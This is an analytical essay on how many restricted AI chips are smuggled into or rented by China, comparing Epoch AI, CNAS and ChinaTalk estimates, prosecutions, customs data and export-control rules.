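Epoch AI's main text puts the detection rate at 10 to 80 per cent, while a note gives 10 to 60. Epoch AI accepts that the evidence can't settle which end is nearer the truth. Lowering the rate from 80 to 10 per cent multiplies the estimate of smuggled chips by eight. The 25 per cent figure is based partly on an analogy with other crimes. Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud, and argues that chip smuggling is more like fraud than drug smuggling because catching one repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments.

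If the 25 per cent figure is right, three smuggled chips are missing from the database for every one in it. The missing chips would amount to about seven more operations the average size of the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, or a very large number of small ones. It seems unlikely that prosecutors and reporters missed seven schemes that large, which is a reason to think the database covers more than 25 per cent of smuggled chips. But cases surface slowly. The alleged Super Micro scheme began around October 2023 and the indictment came in March 2026, so other schemes from 2025 may still be under investigation.

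### Counting sellers inside China

Selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI estimates smuggling by multiplying the number of dealers by the chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Mid-range values of 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that reporters could find the dealers who handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips, which raises the total to about 146,000. The full simulation gives a higher total because a few very large dealers raise it by more than the small ones lower it.

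Epoch AI allows for larger resellers in the months of 2025 when Washington had effectively banned the H20. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips reached China between April and July, including almost $400 million through a single reseller. Over both years, the seller-based estimate has a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

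Epoch AI then averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on cases because indictments contain actual quantities. The published median is 660,000, higher than a weighted average of the two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, which would be below 615,000. The difference arises because Epoch AI averages the simulated runs rather than the medians. In some runs one estimate is so large that its average with the other is still very large, which raises the combined median.

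Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range, which is justified only if their errors are at least partly independent. But five of the 12 cases appear in both estimates, and the chips in the Financial Times report may include some from the Super Micro case. The true range of uncertainty is therefore probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### Three estimates that share their inputs

Two earlier estimates appear to confirm the estimate above. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Its model includes two kinds of smuggler: shell companies that buy modest numbers of chips from resellers, and real cloud companies that act as fronts, buying in bulk and sending on part of what they buy. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk projected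 the CNAS figure for 2024 forward and estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

The medians, in the form in which Epoch AI compares them, are as follows.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | uses the CNAS figure | 169,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | uses the CNAS figure | 159,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | none | 216,000 | 280,000 |
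| H100e, 2025 | none | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, total through 2025 | none | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The three estimates are closer on the number of chips smuggled than on their total compute. Much of the remaining difference comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, and the B200, a common Blackwell, counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk assumed more H100s.

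The agreement among the three estimates is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because they share sources. ChinaTalk's estimate starts from the CNAS estimate. Epoch AI's dealer counts and sales per dealer for 2024 also come from CNAS, and all three draw on the same few newspaper investigations. Epoch AI also thanks Zakaria and the two analysts behind the CNAS model, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, for their comments. If the dealers that reporters met in 2024 were unrepresentative, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

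CNAS collected one piece of evidence itself by searching three Chinese online marketplaces, where its analysts found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who gave their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for whole servers and 400 per listing for single cards, which implied that around 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. A dealer can advertise chips he doesn't have, and several dealers can advertise the same ones.

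### Customs records as a separate check

Customs data offers a way to look for smuggling that doesn't rely on news reports. The usual technique, mirror statistics, compares the exports one country records with the imports its partner records. If smugglers hide a server's destination when it leaves one country but not when it enters the other, the two records should differ.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as server exports to China.

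The gap between Taiwanese and Chinese trade records can arise without smuggling, because China records the country where goods were made, while Taiwan records the country it ships them to. If a Taiwanese factory sells a server to a buyer in Malaysia, who later resells it to Shanghai, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import of Taiwanese goods. Both customs offices have followed their own rules, and the mismatch would appear even if the server were an ordinary one that anyone may sell to China. The gap is good evidence that servers take indirect routes to China, but it doesn't show whether they contain restricted chips.

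Nanos and colleagues also try to show that the servers contain AI chips. They divide the value of the Indonesian and Malaysian shipments by the number of units, get $350,000 to $450,000 each, and conclude that only one type of chip costs that much. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a single chip costs far less. Several cases in Epoch AI's database work out at about $25,000 for an H100, and the Megaspeed figures imply about $36,000 for a B200. But the unit in these records is presumably a server, and an AI server usually holds eight such chips. Eight B200s cost about $290,000 at the manufacturer's price and $435,000 or more on the grey market, so the customs prices fit a Blackwell server quite well.

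They don't match the chips that Nvidia could lawfully sell to China. Epoch AI says China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, with computing power equal to about 220,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). At 0.15 H100e per chip, that is around 1.5 million chips at $12,000 each. A server with eight of them would therefore cost roughly $100,000.

A few expensive machines could produce the same average. For example, nine ordinary servers at $20,000 each and one rack of AI chips at $3.5 million average about $370,000 a unit. The AI rack still accounts for 95 per cent of the money, so the conclusion would hold for the value of the trade but not for the number of machines. A stronger objection is that customs staff may count a whole cabinet of ordinary servers as one unit, which the price data alone can't rule out.

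On this basis, Nanos and colleagues put the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. The Super Micro case works out to about $17,700 per H100e ($2.5 billion ÷ 141,000), and Epoch AI reports that smugglers may charge up to twice the manufacturer's price. At one to two times $17,700, $11 billion would buy roughly 300,000 to 600,000 H100e in one year if all of it were spent on AI servers. That is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 for 2025. This agreement is the best reason to think Epoch AI's estimate is of the right order of magnitude, because the $11 billion figure comes from a different kind of record.

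SemiAnalysis also makes a larger claim, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about twice that with its share of the server, network and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts is at least a million H100e, and more if many of the chips are Blackwells, which do more arithmetic per watt. That is above Epoch AI's median but within its range, and the claim dates from almost a year after Epoch AI's cut-off. Outsiders can check the customs figures but not the 1.5 gigawatts, which rests on data that SemiAnalysis sells and advertises in the article. The firm also believes that the largest source of smuggled chips is re-export from the United States, which the Asian customs records would mostly miss.

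### What prosecutors allege and what defendants have admitted

The largest criminal case involves Super Micro. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, company co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Taiwan-based manager Ruei-Tsang Chang, and broker Ting-Wei Sun got a company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. False papers named that company as the final user, but it repackaged servers and sent them to China. The conspirators allegedly showed auditors thousands of non-working replicas.

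The $2.5 billion is what the company bought. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of that definitely went to China over a few weeks in the spring of 2025, and they allege that most of the rest followed. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and Super Micro itself is not a defendant. The total that reached China and Liaw's role in the conspiracy are still only alleged.

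In an earlier case, the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling. They had "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Using the plea deal, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of the chips as having reached China. At $25,000 each, they would be worth about $44 million, just over a quarter of the $160 million. If the figures in the big cases shrink as much once courts have examined them, Epoch AI's discounts are too small.

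Two other men face charges connected with the Hsu investigation. In a separate case, the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and ship them through Thailand. Neither case would change the totals much.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records for smuggled chips. It found that universities and research institutes in China bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts and through uncredentialed suppliers. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments worth $13.4 million in trade data for 2023 to 2025 that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to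 Hong Kong and China.

At about $30,000 a chip, all of this comes to about 500 chips, or about 0.1 per cent of Epoch AI's count. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents named. The contracts are better evidence of who buys the chips than of how many they buy. They also don't prove a crime, because a contract that names a chip doesn't show when or how the chip entered China.

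### How Nvidia's position changed

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg in Taipei on 17 May 2025, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025) reports his two reasons, that the hardware was too large to smuggle easily and that Nvidia's customers knew the rules and monitored themselves. In the version Fortune carried, Huang said a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons.

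The argument that two-ton systems are too heavy to smuggle was poor. Weight would stop somebody with a suitcase, but a freight company can easily move two tons if the paperwork is in order. The $510 million of servers in the Super Micro indictment allegedly went to China between late April and the middle of the month in which the argument was made.

More public evidence then emerged from the guilty pleas in the Hsu case, the Bloomberg investigation of Megaspeed and the Super Micro indictment. According to Techstrong IT (2026), Huang publicly urged Super Micro to tighten its compliance shortly before the 2026 Computex trade show, days after prosecutors in Taiwan began their first crackdown on illegal exports of AI hardware.

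*Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), written by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, reports that in a closed interview on December 1, Huang said he had seen reports of smuggling and didn't deny them, but would not say whether he stood by his earlier remark. On December 3, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was his first public acknowledgement of smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

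He placed the smuggling far from Nvidia, with "our customers' customers' customer", and maintained that the company had complied with the law. On Megaspeed he conceded less. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by the company but was still investigating, as was the Justice Department. Nvidia had tried to inspect Megaspeed's chips, many of which sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them, and Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia put it on a no-sale list in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. (The hearing also dealt at length with Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which he had not reported to his board.)

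This evidence has changed the debate. In May 2025 Huang could oppose closer policing by saying there was no evidence of chip diversion. Nobody prominent now makes that argument, and the dispute is about how many chips are smuggled and what to do about it. How far Huang's own belief changed is less clear. NPR reports that he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips, so he knew of at least one suspected case when he said there was no evidence.

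His view on whether to sell to China doesn't seem to have changed. The first principle in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), is that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. His view of enforcement did change. He wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and offered to share information with the government. By the test for a crux, the existence of smuggling hardly mattered to his opinion on selling chips, though it did affect his opinion on policing them.

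### Could enforcement cut the flow?

People who want tighter controls usually blame smuggling on too little enforcement effort, and they are partly right. CNAS compared the profits from just three reported smuggling cases, about $140 million, with the $55 million a year that BIS had for enforcing export controls. BIS has since asked for more money, but more officers will help only if they can find out where the chips are.

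*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the buyer means to divert the chips. They must ask questions when they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. But sellers can easily lack that knowledge when chips pass through the chain Huang described, to customers' customers' customers.

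Their paper, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy first published, compares ten ways of checking on exported chips that could be ready in about a year. (Grunewald also worked on the CNAS estimate.) Checking documents scores low because smugglers forge them. Three methods score high: on-site inspections, random requests to return a chip, and location checks.

Inspections are expensive, and the Super Micro case shows that they can fail. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the machines work and look for tampered labels, checks that would probably have exposed the replicas. Inspectors also need a reliable list of the chips that should be in the building, and BIS's export records don't show who holds which chips today.

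Random return requests turn the problem round. BIS would pick a chip by its serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A small number of requests goes a long way. If an owner has secretly sent away a share f of its chips, the chance that n random requests will include at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If Megaspeed really had lost 50,000 of its 136,000 chips, 37 per cent would be missing, and ten requests would have a 99 per cent chance of hitting at least one of them. If an owner diverts only 5 per cent, the chance is 40 per cent with ten requests and about 95 per cent with sixty. The burden on honest owners is small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which already replaced about 0.45 per cent of them each year because of faults. The difficulty is mostly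 administrative, since BIS would need a central register of every chip's owner, and consulates would need staff who can recognise a replica or a swapped serial number.

Location checks have attracted the most political interest, because the Chip Security Act could make them compulsory. A trusted server at a known place messages the chip, the chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server's message can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could answer a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds, but one in Shanghai, 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38.

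Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the check would cost under $1 million for software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers. Even the highest annual figure is half of 1 per cent of the sum in the Super Micro indictment. Others have already tried a simple version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own.

Owners could slow a chip's replies to hide its position, but this wouldn't help a smuggler much. It only makes the chip look further away, and a chip that can't show it is in Malaysia ought to attract attention anyway. Unusually fast private lines are a more serious problem because they could make a chip seem nearer than it is. Ordinary internet routes are slow, and a threshold lenient enough to allow for them leaves room to cheat. An attacker could also take control of one of the trusted servers. More servers close to the risky countries would reduce some of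 these problems.

The biggest gap in location checks is the period between the factory and the data centre, when chips are in boxes and can't respond. The known schemes diverted their servers during that period. Requiring every chip to report from its registered address by a deadline would still help, because a missing report would be a warning. But Huang's remark that servers stay in boxes for months suggests that honest buyers might often miss the deadline too. Nvidia's software is also opt-in, and smugglers won't opt in. Finding a chip in China doesn't bring it back, but it does show BIS which buyer to cut off.

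My reading of these proposals is too optimistic if smugglers simply change routes, and the first results of the November 2026 rule are ambiguous about whether they do.

 

Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries the rule names, that Dell and Super Micro have told customers there that they can't deliver existing orders, and that banks have paused related loans. These reported reactions came within a few weeks. However, if SemiAnalysis is right that most smuggled chips leave from the United States, a rule about Southeast Asia doesn't cover the main route.

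Tighter rules can also make smuggling more profitable. Epoch AI says that the H20 ban of April 2025 increased the incentive to smuggle, and that grey-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted the ban. This partly supports the case for selling more chips legally, since legal sales may replace smuggled chips, but those sales also add to China's compute.

Arrests and seizures are a poor measure of whether enforcement is working, since a rise could mean better policing or more smuggling. If the police got better at finding cases and analysts kept dividing by 25 per cent, estimates like Epoch AI's could rise while the real flow fell. Prices are more informative. In September 2024 the Financial Times, which CNAS cites, reported that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage. Epoch AI reports that smuggled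 chips have sold for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If enforcement reduces smuggling in 2027, that markup should grow, unless Beijing lets in more H200s or Huawei makes enough chips to reduce demand for smuggled ones.

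## How much computing power does China have, and how much do the controls withhold?

China's computing power includes smuggled chips, foreign chips bought lawfully, chips from Huawei and its Chinese rivals, and chips rented in data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, estimates each source separately and adds them up.

| Source | H100e | 90% range |
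|---|---|---|
| Bought lawfully from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

By Epoch AI's count, leading designers have sold AI chips worldwide with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, so China has access to about 14 per cent of that total.

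ChinaTalk considers its estimate of lawful purchases the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies that report their sales. It calls its estimate of rented computing power "the mother of all uncertainties" and expects the total to be right only to within an order of magnitude.

ChinaTalk's range for the total, 1.8 million to 4.8 million, is probably too wide. Its ends are the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures, so the true total would be near either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a range of roughly 2.2 million to 4 million. That narrower range still assumes ChinaTalk has the right method for each source.

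### What American companies sold

| Chip | Main period of sale | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | to October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | October 2023 to April 2025 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |
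| AMD MI308X | same period as the H20 | 32,500 | 22,000 |

The October 2022 rule withheld very little computing power, since an H800 has the same rated compute as an H100. The October 2023 rule had a much bigger effect. Chinese customers bought about 13 times as many H20s as H800s but got less than twice as much rated compute from them. These figures leave out later orders for the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which were still waiting on regulators in April.

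### How far the smuggling dispute can move the total

China's total is about 2.4 million from the other three sources, plus Epoch AI's low, middle or high figure for smuggling. The world total stays at 20 million in all three cases, because it already includes the smuggled chips as Nvidia sales.

| Smuggled H100e | China's total | Share of the world's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 million | 12% |
| 290,000 | 2.7 million | 13% |
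| 660,000 | 3.1 million | 15% |
| 1.6 million | 4.0 million | 20% |

The high estimate is more than five times the low one, but it raises China's total by only about half. Every row of this table is compatible with the argument that the controls work because they leave China with a small minority of the world's compute, and heavy smuggling alone would not prove the controls useless. The renting estimate has as wide a range as ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate, but far fewer people are investigating renting, so research on it would probably narrow the range of the total more than further research on smuggling.

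Smuggling matters more to users who need chips inside the country, such as a military that won't send its data to Malaysia. Excluding rented chips, China has about 1.8 million H100e. Smuggled chips make up a quarter of that by ChinaTalk's figure or a third by Epoch AI's. They are also among the most powerful chips in the country, though Nvidia won't repair them.

### Why other counts say 5 or 10 per cent

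In April 2026, the same month as ChinaTalk's estimate, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. Most of the difference between the two estimates is a matter of definition. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chips are counted by owner, so a chip that ByteDance rents is counted as the cloud company's. On this definition, OpenAI and Anthropic also own almost no compute. Epoch AI also leaves out smuggled chips and tracks only the largest chip designers, including just one Chinese company, Huawei.

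Without rented chips, smuggled chips and chips from the smaller Chinese makers, which the other count also excludes, ChinaTalk's total falls from 2.8 million H100e to about 1.2 million, or 6 per cent of the world's compute. The two counts then nearly match, so they hardly disagree about facts. On either count, China has less compute than Google, which owns about 5 million H100e.

A later count uses customs records to track where chips end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* introduces the explorer that presents this count, released in October 2026. It shows that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. A Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains that the method works because Taiwan packages almost all advanced AI chips. Chips in a Malaysian data centre count as Malaysia's,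 whoever rents them. ChinaTalk's figure for compute inside China, 1.8 million H100e, is about 9 per cent of the world's, so these two estimates are also close, although the customs count runs into 2026.

何 adds that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number. Since those chips provide 10 per cent of the compute, the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

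ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by Nick Corvino, who worked backwards from the compute China would need to train its models and run them for users. He also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, and the two analysts compared notes only after finishing. Both estimates have wide ranges, so the match was partly luck, but it makes it less likely that either is wrong by a factor of three.

A speech on a Chinese government website, which a reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed out, gave an official figure for the country's AI compute of 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. The figure is hard to use without knowing how many bits each number in those calculations has. Chinese agencies usually quote AI compute in 16-bit arithmetic, which would make it about 1.6 million H100e. That is more than Epoch AI's ownership count and slightly less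 than ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China. If the figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, it would be half as much, and if it is for 32-bit arithmetic, it would exceed the world total. The quoted figure also comes without a list of the machines it includes.

These totals go out of date quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the compute in newly sold chips grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock grows at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million H100e by the end of 2026, and China would have less than 6 per cent of that if it had added nothing since 2025.

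### Renting chips abroad

To rent computing power, a Chinese company signs a contract with a data centre operator, often for years. Its engineers log in over the internet, upload their code and training data, run the job, and download the finished model. Tan (2026) noted in May, in the Carnegie Endowment article *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, that this was legal even when the data centre was in the United States.

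Delays over long distances probably don't stop Chinese companies from using rented chips abroad for large training runs, though ChinaTalk thinks they probably do. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the building, so the customer's distance hardly matters. Distance would be a problem only for a run split between China and another country. Tan also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. A reader of ChinaTalk's article suggested a more plausible obstacle, Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad.

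Only a few deals have public chip counts. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 B200s. At 2.5 H100e a chip, the two deals total about 43,000 H100e, or 4 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate for rented computing power. The chips that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites would add about 190,000 H100e if Chinese customers used all of them. Even then, published counts would cover less than a quarter of the estimate.

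ChinaTalk estimated the missing figures by using ranges for known projects, the largest of which is a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and adding a multiplier for undiscovered deals. It asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. It knows least about the neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI chips, although it has heard many stories of Chinese customers approaching them.

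Washington had some reasons not to restrict renting. Tan points out that American intelligence agencies can legally collect information on foreigners from American cloud companies, so they may be able to see what Chinese developers are doing when they rent. This would also explain why Chinese companies seem to prefer data centres outside the United States. Restricting renting is also a threat that Washington can carry out only once. Tan warns that doing so early could speed up China's own chipmaking and invite retaliation, for instance over magnets, 93 per cent of which are made in China.

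The argument for restricting chip rental is that a ban on buying a chip does little if the same company can rent one. Renting can't replace ownership for everything, since a weapon in the field needs its own chip, but Tan considers it more than sufficient for training leading models and analysing intelligence.

### What the November 2026 rule changes

BIS has now carried out the threat. Without a licence, an overseas data centre can supply Chinese companies with at most the compute of about 300 B200s. INF Tech's cluster was more than seven times that size and Tencent's about 50 times. Splitting the work among small sites would be of little help to a Chinese company, even if it kept them unlinked as the rule requires. Replacing ChinaTalk's figure of a million rented H100e that way would take about 1,350 data centres.

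Three gaps look more useful to Chinese companies.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see next, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat. ByteDance could use this exemption for TikTok's video recommendations. But the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and Tan says cloud companies generally don't monitor what their customers run, though they could.

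The rule also covers only data centres outside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad. BIS can do little about this under current law, because a sale inside the country isn't an export, even when the buyer's parent company is foreign. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the power to act.

Chinese customers can still get around the rules by renting through a shell company and hiding their location with a VPN. BIS requires data centres to check who owns or controls their customers, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status under the export rules. How well these measures work will depend on data centre operators, who lose revenue when they turn customers away.

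Server deliveries halted and loans were paused soon after the rule. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data centre operators who had signed Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. In the five countries where BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips, the easiest lawful buyers are companies with American parents, so some of this compute may pass to American users. According to Rhodium Group, on 23 November Commerce also put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them.

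All this is evidence that suppliers and lenders are frightened, but it doesn't show how much compute Chinese companies have lost, since the chips already running in Johor or Jakarta still work. Operators who were serving Chinese customers before the rule have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and what they do then will be much better evidence of that loss.

Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, together with an end to H200 licences, would widen the American lead in compute in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. The estimate compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. If the American total stayed the same, the measures would halve China's compute. ChinaTalk's figures are consistent with this, since smuggled and rented chips make up 52 per cent of its total.

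In a looser scenario, the US government lets Chinese companies rent computing power from the big American cloud providers. The US lead then peaks at 7 times in 2027 and shrinks to 5 or 3 times by 2030, depending on how many chips China makes.

### How much would China have without controls?

Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s, which gave them the computing power of 224,000 H100s. At roughly $25,000 per H100, the same money would have bought about 720,000 H100s. The controls on this one product therefore deprived Chinese buyers of the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, slightly more than ChinaTalk's estimate of everything they smuggled.

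The result is very different for running models. Together, the 1.5 million H20s can read their memory about 2.5 times as fast as 720,000 H100s could. A company that mainly wanted to serve existing models to a few users at a time on each chip may have lost nothing.

A broader estimate can start from China's share of Nvidia's revenue, which was 26 per cent before the 2022 controls. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, equates this to 16 per cent of sales by all American AI chip designers. If China had kept that share, it would have bought about 3.1 million H100e of American chips by the end of 2025. With the 900,000 it got from Chinese makers, it would have had 4 million, compared with the 2.8 million it has. By this rough estimate, the controls withheld about 30 per cent of the compute China would otherwise have had.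 If nobody had smuggled or rented any chips, the controls would have withheld about two-thirds.

An estimate based on prices gives a similar result. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60 per cent more than it would without controls. The same money therefore buys them about 63 per cent as much compute (1 ÷ 1.6).

Both estimates rely on guesses about what Chinese companies would have spent. According to the AI Futures Project, public reports indicate that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did. Export controls explain only part of that gap. Brookings attributes the Chinese labs' shortage of compute to limited capital as well as the controls, and notes that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. If Chinese companies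 couldn't have afforded their old share of Nvidia's output, the controls withheld less than 30 per cent. But some may have spent little because there were few chips worth buying, in which case the controls withheld more.

Freer sales would also have left Huawei a smaller market, so China might have made fewer than 900,000 H100e itself. The size of this difference is one of the main points of dispute over whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry.

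### What selling stronger chips would do

IFP made its calculation in October 2025, when the Trump administration was considering the B30A, a planned Nvidia chip with half the power of the top Blackwell, the B300, at about half the price. It would have been more than 12 times as powerful as an H20. IFP assumed that American designers would produce chips worth 6.89 million B300s in 2026 (about 26 million H100e), that Chinese makers would produce 167,000, and that three-quarters of the American chips not going to China would stay with American buyers. The American lead in newly acquired compute is then:

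Lead = 0.75 × (6.89 − kS) ÷ (0.167 + S)

S is the compute that China buys or smuggles, in millions of B300s. The factor k is 0 if chipmakers can produce more to meet Chinese demand, and 1 if their output is fixed, so that every chip that goes to China leaves one fewer for other buyers. If 16 per cent of American output goes to China, S is about 1.13. The lead is then 4.0 if output can grow and 3.3 if it is fixed.

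| What China gets | Lead if output can grow | Lead if output is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No American chips | 31 times | 31 times |
| 4% of American chips, all smuggled | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| Nvidia's pre-2022 share of sales | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| Heavy sales by all American designers | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

IFP's figure of 4 per cent for smuggling, which it scaled from CNAS's estimate for 2024, is fairly close to a later estimate. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is 480,000 H100e, or about 3.5 per cent of the American output that IFP estimated for that year.

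The 31-fold lead is less convincing because it ignores renting. If Chinese companies rented an extra million H100e in 2026, about as much as ChinaTalk estimates they had in total by April, the lead would fall to about 12-fold without any chips being sold or smuggled into China. The bottom rows are based on the assumption that China buys as much as it can, but Beijing has been turning American chips away. Washington has also allowed sales of only the H200, which is weaker than the B30A. IFP also opposes the sales, though it states its assumptions openly and its arithmetic is easy to check.

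### Is a chip sold to China one fewer for an American buyer?

CNAS (2026), in a May paper on the chip shortage, says that selling chips to China leaves fewer for American AI developers. If that is right, the sales strengthen Chinese developers and also leave American ones short of chips.

Whether sales to China leave American customers with fewer chips depends on which chips are sold. A B30A has one logic die and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory, while a B300 has two dies and eight stacks, so when the factories are full, making two B30As for China uses up the parts for one B300. In a later analysis of H200 exports, IFP counted a sale as harmful to American customers if it ran down stock they would have bought, or used factory capacity that would have made them chips as good or better. It found only weak public evidence that selling the existing stock of H200s at current prices would harm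 them, given low worldwide sales of that generation of chips.

Whether chipmakers' output is fixed probably matters less to the balance with China than the argument over it suggests. In IFP's scenario with Nvidia's old market share, allowing the sales lowers the American lead from about 11 to 4.0, and fixing output lowers it further, to 3.3. American companies waiting for chips have more reason to care, because with output fixed they and other non-Chinese buyers would lose 16 per cent of their supply.

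## How many AI chips can China make itself?

According to ChinaTalk's count, Chinese chipmakers had supplied about a third of the compute available to China by the end of 2025. The timing claim depends on how fast that supply grows. If China can meet its own needs by 2028, the controls will be useful for about two more years. If it can't until after 2030, they could matter for the rest of the decade.

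A country's output of AI compute is the product of two numbers:

Compute produced = number of chips × compute of each chip

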